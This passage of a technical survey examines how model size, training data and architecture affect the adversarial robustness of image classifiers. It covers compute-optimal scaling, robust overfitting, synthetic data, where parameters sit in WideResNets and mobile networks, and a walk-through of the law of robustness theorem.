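A developer who needs a small network can depart from the compute-optimal size and train on more images instead. Let N\* and D\* be the optimal size and amount of data for some budget. Shrink the network to ωN\*, and let m be the factor by which the data must grow to keep the loss the same. The irreducible loss cancels, which leaves

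$$\frac{A}{N^{*\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{*\beta}}=\frac{A}{(\omega N^*)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(mD^*)^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum, making the network 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged to first order. This requires αA/N\*^α = βB/D\*^β, so the size term divided by the data term equals β/α, or about 0.96. The two limits contribute almost equally to the loss. Substituting the ratio and solving for m gives

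$$m=\left[1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\omega^{-\alpha}-1\right)\right]^{-1/\beta}$$

This is Bartoldson and colleagues' exchange rate between size and data, written for the optimal starting point. Image quality drops out of it. With their fitted exponents, it gives these costs:

| Network size relative to the optimum | Training images needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
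| 1/4 | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/8 | 67 times | 8.4 times |
| 1/10 | 208 times | 21 times |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more compute, while the rounded exponents give 14%. Each further reduction adds more compute than the last, and a network a tenth of the optimal size needs about 200 times as many images.

### The size below which data cannot compensate

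More data can shrink the data term to zero but does nothing to the size term. Once the size term of the smaller network equals the sum of the two original terms, the network would need infinitely many images to match the original loss. In the formula for m, this happens when the bracket reaches zero:

$$\omega_{\min}=\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\alpha}=\left(1+\frac{0.24}{0.23}\right)^{-1/0.24}\approx 0.051$$

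This floor is calculated from Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, and they do not report it themselves. It means that a network with less than about 5% of the optimal number of parameters cannot match the optimal network's loss, however much data it trains on. If 79 million parameters is optimal for the run that reached 71.59%, the floor for that level of robustness is about 4 million. If the 366-million-parameter network is close to optimal for its budget, the floor for 73.71% is about 19 million, more parameters than a ResNet-18 has. A network below the floor can still learn, but its robust accuracy will level off lower.

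The percentage depends little on the choice of fit. Two alternative sets of exponents in the same study give 4.6% and 5.3%. A bigger concern is that the fit left out runs that trained networks under 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded these runs because small networks underfit large datasets, and their smallest network did worse than the formula predicts when it had a lot of data. Putting the runs back hardly changed the constants, but the formula is still least reliable for small networks with abundant data, the case that matters here. The true floor is probably higher than 5%. The estimate applies only to WideResNets trained from scratch with this recipe, and other architectures or training methods could have a different floor.

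### Why robustness needs more examples

Even a model with enough capacity may need far more data to become robust than to classify clean inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class problem where a linear classifier is sufficient for both tasks.

Each input has d coordinates and a label y, either +1 or −1. The input equals yθ\* plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Each coordinate of θ\* has size 1, and σ = c × d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. When d is large, the noise in any one coordinate hides the signal, but the evidence adds up across coordinates.

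A single labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives a usable weight vector w, equal to θ\* plus noise. On a new clean input, the signal contributes about d to the score and the noise typically contributes about c²d, so the score usually has the right sign.

If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, the score can fall by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise of size about σ, so the fall is roughly εσd = εc × d^(5/4), which exceeds d when d is large enough. The attacker exploits many small noise weights at once, as in Suggala and colleagues' linear example.

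Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. The attack then lowers the score by at most about

$$\varepsilon d\left(1+\frac{c\,d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

For a fixed ε below 1, this stays safely under d only if n grows in proportion to √d. Schmidt and colleagues showed that other learning methods also need many more examples, and the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the requirement as order √d. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Photographs don't follow this Gaussian model, so 55 doesn't predict how much more data CIFAR-10 would need, but the proof shows that data can limit robustness even when capacity does not.

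### Robust overfitting

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and large networks overfit them during adversarial training, as the wide ResNet did in 2017. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice, Wong and Kolter, found that early stopping is a simple remedy that works well. It measures robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeps the weights from the point where it was highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training of a WideResNet-34-20 reaches 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, about nine points more than Mądry and colleagues' public model, which is half as wide.

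Extra images delay overfitting. For example, Gowal and colleagues trained a 36-million-parameter network with and without them. Without extra images, robust accuracy peaked at 50.80% after 200 passes over the data and fell to 50.16% after 400. With 500,000 extra images, it reached 58.41% after 400 CIFAR-10-equivalent passes and fell to 56.98% after 800. The extra images therefore raised the best robust accuracy by 7.6 points without enlarging the network, more than twice the gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters.

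Rice, Wong and Kolter found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy, provided that training stopped early. Overfitting therefore doesn't mean that a smaller network is better, and a large network limited by data can still be more robust than a small one.

### What synthetic images changed

Gowal and colleagues took their extra images from a large web collection of real photographs and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, but going to one million lowered it to 58.89%. The additional photographs were less likely to show any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

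Image generators removed this limit, since they can produce new pictures of the right classes indefinitely. RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for several sizes of network trained with synthetic images:

| Network | Parameters | 1 million images, 2021 | 100 million images, 2021 | 20 or 50 million better images, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.63% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 60.75% | 63.44% | 67.31% |
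| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.25% | 66.11% | 70.69% |

In the last column, the smaller WideResNet was trained with 20 million generated images and the larger one with 50 million. Both improved by about four points over 2021 with fewer images, because the newer diffusion model generated better images. The training recipes also changed between columns, so not all of the gain is due to data. Larger networks are more robust in every column, but data can make up for a large difference in size. The 36-million-parameter network of 2023 is more robust than Gowal and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network of 2020, which was trained with 500,000 extra photographs.

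Vision transformers depend on synthetic data even more. These networks divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, without the built-in local filters of a convolutional network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with about a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16. Under 40-step PGD, it reached 56.9% accuracy when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training images were synthetic.

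The same study compared two ways of using about three times as much compute. A larger transformer, which trained at about a third of the speed, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the original transformer for three times as long raised accuracy to 72.52%. As in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, the smaller network with more training did slightly better. Wu and colleagues then trained the larger transformer for five times as long as before and reached 74.97%.

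### Other attacks and other kinds of data

Increasing model size can appear to help much more when the perturbations are not worst-case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image models of many sizes against perturbations such as random noise, geometric masks and common corruptions. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Few of these perturbations were computed from a model's gradients, so this trend doesn't show how the models would perform against PGD or AutoAttack.

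Larger language models also seem to need less compute to gain robustness, relative to their original training compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. It measured the compute needed to bring the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose words or word fragments, below 10%. For spam detection, this compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of the original training compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. For film reviews, the exponent was 0.35.

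These models still needed a strong attack during training. The spam classifiers missed the target at every size when they were trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens, much as FGSM training had failed against PGD in 2017.

### The leaderboards in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, belonged to a version of the same network with MeanSparse, an operation applied after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. RobustBench ranked this version second because an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues' transformer was not on the list, but its AutoAttack score of 74.97% was higher than the first-placed network's, and its clean accuracy was 95.76%.

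Bunzel reports a top AutoAttack score of 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The network, Swin-L, is a large transformer. It also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score too. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024.

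## Width, depth and where the parameters sit

The scaling formula for CIFAR-10 measures network size only by parameter count. It was derived only from WideResNets, which all distribute their layers in the same proportions. When researchers vary those proportions, networks with the same number of parameters can differ by several percentage points in robust accuracy, and some small networks are more robust than much larger ones.

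### How a WideResNet distributes its parameters

A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages. Each stage is a series of residual blocks, and each block has two convolutional layers and a shortcut connection. From one stage to the next, the resolution halves and the number of channels doubles. WideResNet-34-10 has five blocks in each stage, and a count of its weights gives this distribution:

| Stage | Resolution | Channels | Weights in a typical layer | Multiply-adds in a typical layer | Share of all parameters |
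|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 0.23 million | 236 million | 5% |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 0.92 million | 236 million | 19% |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 3.69 million | 236 million | 76% |

A typical layer needs the same amount of arithmetic in every stage but has 16 times as many weights in the last stage as in the first. Removing layers from the last stage therefore shrinks the parameter count quickly, while adding layers to the first stage hardly raises it.

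### A grid of 125 networks

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 WideResNets, one for each combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage. They kept the width fixed, trained with PGD at 8/255 and tested with 20-step PGD. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six percentage points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million.

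The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The top five designs all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard design. Its extra early layers increase the computation from about 6.7 to 7.6 billion multiply-adds per image, so it isn't faster.

When Huang and colleagues cut the last stage's width multiplier from 10 to 4, the network shrank from 46 million to 17 million parameters and needed about 28% fewer multiply-adds. Its robust accuracy rose from about 52% to 55%. Narrowing either of the earlier stages lowered robust accuracy, and removing the last stage altogether lowered it by two points compared with the standard network.

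The team then scaled the narrowed design up and down, keeping its proportions:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The version with 4.27 million parameters is about two points more robust than the standard network with 46 million. Size still matters within the family, especially at the small end, where going from 4.27 to 1.07 million parameters lowers robustness by 3.2 points.

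Huang and colleagues also narrowed the last stage of three smaller networks to 40% of its original width. The networks were VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutions; DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers; and a network designed by an algorithm called DARTS. The last two columns give robust accuracy before and after the narrowing. GAMA is a 100-step attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's.

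| Network | Parameters | 20-step PGD | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23 → 5.83 million | 45.46% → 45.97% | 40.65% → 41.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96 → 6.00 million | 54.79% → 55.16% | 51.00% → 51.44% |
| DARTS network | 6.58 → 2.53 million | 54.23% → 55.01% | 50.74% → 50.94% |

The gains at each run's best checkpoint were small, but the networks had 14% to 62% fewer parameters. The PGD gains were larger by the end of training, at 2.9 points for the DARTS network, so a narrower last stage may help partly by reducing overfitting.

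Architecture made a much bigger difference than the cut. Before any narrowing, DenseNet-121 was about ten points more robust than VGG-11 under GAMA, with fewer parameters. It also slightly outperformed a WideResNet with 66 million parameters, which scored 50.40%. Some of DenseNet's advantage over VGG may come from its connections between distant layers. Shortcut connections need not add parameters, and *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that very narrow networks with them were more robust at most depths than those without.

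### Why a narrower last stage might help

For a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights, Huang and colleagues proved that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j the standard deviation of its weights. If the σ_j stay fixed, making every layer four times as wide doubles each factor, and each additional layer adds another factor. Wider and deeper networks can therefore be steeper. But this is only an upper bound, and standard initialization makes σ_j smaller in wider layers, which cancels much of the growth. The bound also treats all layers alike, so it can't explain why narrowing helps only in the last stage.

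Huang and colleagues measured the sensitivity of trained networks by comparing, for each test image, the change in a network's output under PGD with the change in its input. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's output less sensitive but did not reduce the sensitivity of the whole network, whereas narrowing the last stage did reduce it. They conjecture that narrowing the last stage has this effect because that stage is closest to the output.

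### Wider networks can be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change its answer. Perturbation stability, their term for the share of images that meet the second requirement, ignores the labels, so a network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable.

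Their training loss has a term for each requirement:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

λ is the weight placed on stability. When λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES replaces the difference in the bracket with a measure of how much the network's predicted probabilities change.

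Every robust error is either a mistake on the clean image or a correct prediction that the attack changes to a wrong one. The table divides errors this way for WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES at three widths, first with λ = 6, the usual value, and then with the best value Wu and colleagues found for each width. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Width | Parameters | λ | Clean errors | Correct answers overturned | Robust accuracy |
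|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 million | 6 | 23.74% | 28.45% | 47.81% |
| 1 | 0.46 million | 9 | 26.22% | 25.77% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 11.5 million | 6 | 15.56% | 29.99% | 54.45% |
| 5 | 11.5 million | 12 | 18.41% | 25.98% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 46 million | 6 | 15.10% | 30.72% | 54.18% |
| 10 | 46 million | 18 | 17.79% | 25.78% | 56.43% |

With λ = 6, doubling the width from 5 to 10 lowers clean error by half a point, but the attack overturns 0.7 points more correct answers, so the larger network is slightly less robust. With the best λ for each width, the attack overturns about 26% at every size, so the wider networks' advantage comes entirely from making fewer mistakes on clean images.

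The regularization weight has to grow with width because wider networks can have steeper losses. The bracket in the training loss is at most ε times the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues proved that this slope is at most of order √(mH) for a fully connected network with H layers of m units, if its weights stay close to their initial values. The bound therefore roughly triples when the width grows tenfold. The weights of real networks move further from their initial values than the proof assumes, but the slopes measured during training also grew with width.

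This gives a way to choose λ. Wu and colleagues tuned it on a very narrow network and recorded the ratio of the clean loss to the bracketed term. When they trained a wider network, they raised λ whenever the bracketed term became too large relative to the clean loss. For width 10, λ settled at 16.4 and robust accuracy reached 56.46%, with about a quarter of the computation needed to try six values by hand.

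The same effect may partly explain why the wide ResNet of 2017 was only slightly more robust than the simple one. When Wu and colleagues trained networks of nearly the same two sizes with λ = 1, they found the same gap of 2.1 points. When they used the best λ for each network, the gap was 6.5 points.

Compact classifiers do better with a smaller λ than wide ones. A network with 0.46 million parameters has robust accuracy one point lower and clean accuracy 3.7 points lower when trained with λ = 18, the best value for the widest network, than with λ = 9.

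### Comparisons at a fixed budget

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compared architectures that need about the same arithmetic, roughly 5 billion multiply-adds per image. Three came from neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the operations in a block and the connections between them. All five networks used the same TRADES recipe:

| Network | Design | Parameters | AutoAttack accuracy |
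|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | Search | 33.3 million | 47.48% |
| RACL | Search | 32.5 million | 51.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | By hand | 36.5 million | 51.66% |
| AdvRush | Search | 32.6 million | 52.90% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | By hand | 19.2 million | 54.42% |

According to *HERCULES* (2026), RACL searches for robust networks by penalizing an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, while RobNet briefly trains each candidate on attacked images and then tests it. Neither method beat the ordinary WideResNet in this comparison.

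RobustResNet-A1 follows design rules drawn from experiments on hundreds of networks. Only about a fifth of its blocks are in the last stage, which has the smallest width multiplier, much as Huang and colleagues recommend. It is deeper and narrower than a WideResNet that uses the same amount of compute, and has a different type of block. It was more robust than even WideResNet-70-16, which scored 52.80% with 267 million parameters.

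For *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained over 150 networks on ImageNet, most with about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. Changing the number of blocks in ResNet-50's four stages from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1 raised accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33%. The parameter count stayed the same, but the 27 blocks need over 50% more arithmetic than the original 16. After several further changes, AutoAttack accuracy was 44.14%, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50 under the same full PGD training.

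Those further changes included replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smoother activation function, which alone added 3.6 points to ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that smooth activations mostly failed to beat ReLU with a basic training recipe, though SiLU did better with a longer one. Results also conflict for squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales channels. It added 2.2 points and 8% more parameters on ImageNet, but subtracted 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 until the researchers gave it its own shortcut connection. The results of both studies favour batch normalization. Switching ResNet-50 to instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately, cut its robust accuracy to 8.54%.

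*NERO-Net* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided this problem by testing 6,466 small architectures after ordinary training. At the same parameter count, mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. However, a network that resists some attacks after ordinary training may not be the one that benefits most from PGD training, so comparisons between adversarially trained networks are more relevant to questions about capacity.

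### The blocks in mobile networks

Phone classifiers often use layers with fewer weights than those in these networks. An ordinary 3 × 3 layer with w channels has 9w² weights. A depthwise separable layer replaces it with one 3 × 3 filter per channel, which takes 9w weights, and a 1 × 1 convolution that mixes the channels, which takes w². With 160 channels, this reduces the number of weights from 230,400 to 27,040. MobileNetV2 puts its depthwise filters in an inverted bottleneck, a block that widens a narrow layer, usually sixfold, applies the filters and narrows it again. The ordinary bottleneck in ResNet-50 narrows the layer before filtering.

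Peng and colleagues tested depthwise filters and inverted bottlenecks separately, at ResNet-50's parameter count. Depthwise filters made almost no difference when the weights they saved went into extra channels, with robust accuracy at 30.45%, compared with 30.43% without them. Inverted bottlenecks lowered robust accuracy to 27.32% when the middle of each block was twice as wide as its ends, and to 25.30% when it was four times as wide.

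This test probably exaggerates the harm to a mobile network. It used ordinary 3 × 3 filters in the wide middle layers, which took up so much of the budget that the ends of the blocks shrank from 256–2,048 channels to 16–200. Depthwise filters would have avoided most of this shrinkage. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* also found that inverted bottlenecks never performed best, but its networks were much larger than a phone classifier. Neither study reports testing inverted bottlenecks with depthwise filters at a fixed small size.

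Complete small networks give more direct evidence. Peng and colleagues trained several on ImageNet with a fast recipe based on FGSM and tested them with 10-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1 million | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 million | 41.60% | 21.89% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 48.78% | 26.90% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 7 million | 49.99% | 0.01% |
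| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 52.29% | 28.72% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 46.59% | 24.64% |

EfficientNet-B0 consists mainly of inverted bottlenecks with depthwise filters. It has less than half as many parameters as ResNet-18 but was 2.3 points more robust, so these blocks don't rule out robustness. MobileNetV2, which uses similar blocks, was 2.8 points less robust than ResNet-18 with a third as many parameters. EfficientNet-B0 also has squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, which may account for part of its five-point lead over MobileNetV2.

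The two failures are harder to interpret. SqueezeNet scored exactly what it would have by giving every image the same label, as the smallest MNIST networks did. ShuffleNetV2 learned to classify clean images but had no resistance to PGD. ResNet-50 failed in the same way under this recipe when the team made its first filters smaller, so the cause may be the fast training rather than a lack of capacity.

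Evidence from ordinarily trained networks adds little. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports that six ways of cleaning up attacked images all failed to protect MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 against FGSM, but the attack also succeeded on ResNet-50 at least 94% of the time before any clean-up. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2021) gives better evidence that separable layers can be robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag replaced the ordinary convolutions in robust networks with a generalized form of depthwise separable layer, without retraining, and the networks stayed robust and ran much faster.

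Redistributing the parameters of mobile networks is also worth testing. By a count of its layers, MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10 has about three quarters of its weights after the last drop in resolution, nearly the same share as WideResNet-34-10. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that narrowing that part could improve robustness, but they didn't try it on a MobileNet. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) offer a practical way to explore such changes. They trained a single large network, in ResNet and MobileNet versions, that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller networks with shared weights. A separate model predicted a smaller network's robust accuracy from its dimensions, with a typical error of 0.7 points.

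### What good placement is worth at a fixed size

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with a smaller network and added channels during training where a score indicated they were most needed. The final network had 21% fewer parameters than ResNet-18 but needed nearly the same amount of computation. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.94%, compared with 51.70% for ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. A network grown into the standard ResNet-18 shape reached 56.52%, so only about 0.4 of the 5.2-point gain came from the final placement of the channels, and the rest came from the training method.

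This network and the three small ones that Huang and colleagues narrowed all lost parameters, so their gains understate what placement would be worth at a fixed size. The scaled WideResNets allow a rough correction. In that family, halving the parameter count costs about 0.5 points between 17 and 4 million parameters and about 1.6 points between 4 and 1 million. Adding back the expected cost of the lost parameters gives these estimates for 20-step PGD:

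| Network | Parameters removed | Measured gain | Estimated gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 14% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| ResNet-18 | 21% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| VGG-11 | 37% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| DARTS network | 62% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |

Placing parameters better can therefore add roughly half a point to two points for a compact classifier that is already reasonably designed. A badly proportioned network can gain more, as the six-point spread among 20-million-parameter WideResNets shows. The correction behind the first estimate assumes that all four networks respond to size as WideResNets do, which matters most for the DARTS network.

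## The law of robustness and its proof

Placing a compact classifier's parameters better raises its robust accuracy by only a point or two. The law of robustness is a theorem that sets a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy training data. The fewer parameters the model has, the higher this limit. With a larger Lipschitz constant, a given margin guarantees that a prediction stays correct only within a smaller radius of the input.

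### The 2020 conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, which have two layers of weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x+b_\ell)$$

Here ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The training set consists of n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. The labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The conjecture is that, for nearly every dataset of this kind, a network that fits all the labels must satisfy

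$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm and c is a positive constant.

About n/d neurons are enough to memorize the labels, because each neuron has about d weights. With so few neurons, the conjectured lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is of order √d, much larger than the data require. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than a distance of 1 apart, and the labels differ by at most 2, so some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 passes through all of them. Under the conjecture, a network needs roughly n neurons to be about as smooth as that function, which is about d times as many as it needs to memorize the labels.

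With n neurons, a smooth fit is easy to construct. Neuron i computes 10 × ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9), which equals 1 at the data point x_i and is zero outside a small cap of the sphere around it. The caps do not overlap, so the sum of the neurons, each multiplied by the label of its data point, fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. If the conjecture is true, no network with far fewer neurons can fit the labels as smoothly.

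Bubeck and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on 10,000 random points, with d ranging from 10 to 5,000. They estimated the Lipschitz constant by the steepest gradient at 1,000 new random points, which can only underestimate it. As d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons, as the conjecture predicts.

The team proved only special cases, such as the one where n is about as large as d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor, when the activation function is piecewise linear, such as ReLU. For other activation functions, much of the conjecture is still open.

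A two-layer network with k neurons has about p = kd parameters, so √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p). The second expression is defined for any model with p parameters and appears in the general theorem.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law in 2021 for a very broad range of models, including deep networks. Suppose a model fits its training labels with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. Then, with high probability over the random draw of the training data,

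$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where ≳ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The ε in this formula is a gap in training error and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. For a fixed amount of noise and a fixed gap, a model needs about nd parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded, whereas about n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels.

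The theorem first assumes that the model has p bounded parameters and that its output depends on them smoothly. Let W be the largest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters. Let J be the largest ratio of a change in the output, at any input, to the change in the parameters that causes it. Both may be large, because the bound depends on them only through the logarithm of WJ.

The second assumption is isoperimetry, which concerns the inputs. A distribution in d dimensions satisfies it with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

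$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

for every t ≥ 0, where 𝔼f is the average of f over the distribution. In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore almost constant on almost all inputs. For example, take Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate, for which c = 1, and let d be 3,072. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 then differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes behave similarly.

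A distribution of both cat and ship photographs would probably violate isoperimetry, because a smooth function might be near +1 on all the cats and near −1 on all the ships. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also allow mixtures of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry. The mixture may have up to about n/log n components, nearly as many as the n data points. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary input distributions, which lacks the factor d inside the root.

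The third assumption is that the labels contain noise. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, and a random 10% of the recorded labels have the wrong sign. The average label for a given input is then +0.8 or −0.8, and the variance around it is σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A function that predicts these averages has a mean squared error of 0.36, and no function can do better on new data. A network that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero. This is ε = 0.36 below the noise level σ², so the factor ε/σ equals 0.36/0.6 = 0.6.

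A result of this kind requires some noise in the labels. If the labels came exactly from a smooth function with few parameters, such as a linear one, a small model could fit them perfectly and remain smooth. The law also does not apply to a model whose training error stays at or above σ². Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could therefore avoid the need for a large model, and they see support for this in Rice, Wong and Kolter's experiments on robust overfitting.

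The conference version of the theorem has ε where the later version has ε/σ. Labels lie between −1 and 1, so σ is at most 1 and the later version is at least as strong. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, rederived the conference version with all its constants. For a single isoperimetric distribution, his result holds with 99% probability in this form:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,\big(p\log(48WJ/\varepsilon)+7.4\big)}}$$

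The theorem requires n to be at least about 30,000/ε². The factor 1/512 comes from generous estimates in the proof, and Peter does not claim it is the best possible. This factor makes the guaranteed Lipschitz constant very small unless nd is enormous compared with p, so the theorem is more informative about how smoothness scales with size than about the Lipschitz constant of a particular network.

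### One smooth function and random labels

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen independently of the data. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and must exactly match labels that are random signs.

The average of f cannot be close to both +1 and −1. It must be at least 1 away from one of them, say +1. By isoperimetry, the chance that f equals +1 at a random input is at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n points have the label +1, and the points are independent, so the chance that f is right on all of them is at most about

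$$\Big(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\Big)^{n/2}$$

Without the constants, this is exp(−nd/L²).

With n = 1,000, d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 5, the expression is about 10^−4,192. Guessing the 1,000 labels by flipping a coin would succeed with probability 10^−301. The smooth function does far worse because it gives nearly the same output everywhere, while the labels change sign at random.

The estimated chance, exp(−nd/L²), is higher for a steeper function. When L reaches √d, it rises to exp(−n), which is comparable to guessing, and isoperimetry no longer helps. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), when L is below √(d/c), isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that the outputs are bounded.

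### From one function to a whole model class

A model with adjustable parameters can compute many functions, and training picks one after seeing the labels. Suppose first that the model can compute only N different functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L. The chance that at least one of them fits is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)$$

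This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A class that contains a smooth fit must therefore be very large.

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, but many of them are nearly identical. The proof replaces them with a finite net, a set of parameter settings chosen so that every allowed setting is close to one of them. If the distance is at most ε/(16J), moving to the nearest member of the net changes the output by at most ε/16 at every input. This raises the training error by at most ε/2, so if a network fits below the noise, the nearest member of the net does too.

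The number of settings in the net is at most (48WJ/ε)^p, because each of the p parameters adds another dimension to fill. Peter takes the net only from settings whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L, so the estimate for a single smooth function applies to every member. The logarithm of the size of the net is

$$\log N\;\le\; p\,\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}$$

When WJ is one million and ε = 0.1, each parameter contributes about 20. If WJ were a million times larger, each would contribute about 34. Because the contribution grows so slowly, the theorem can allow large weights.

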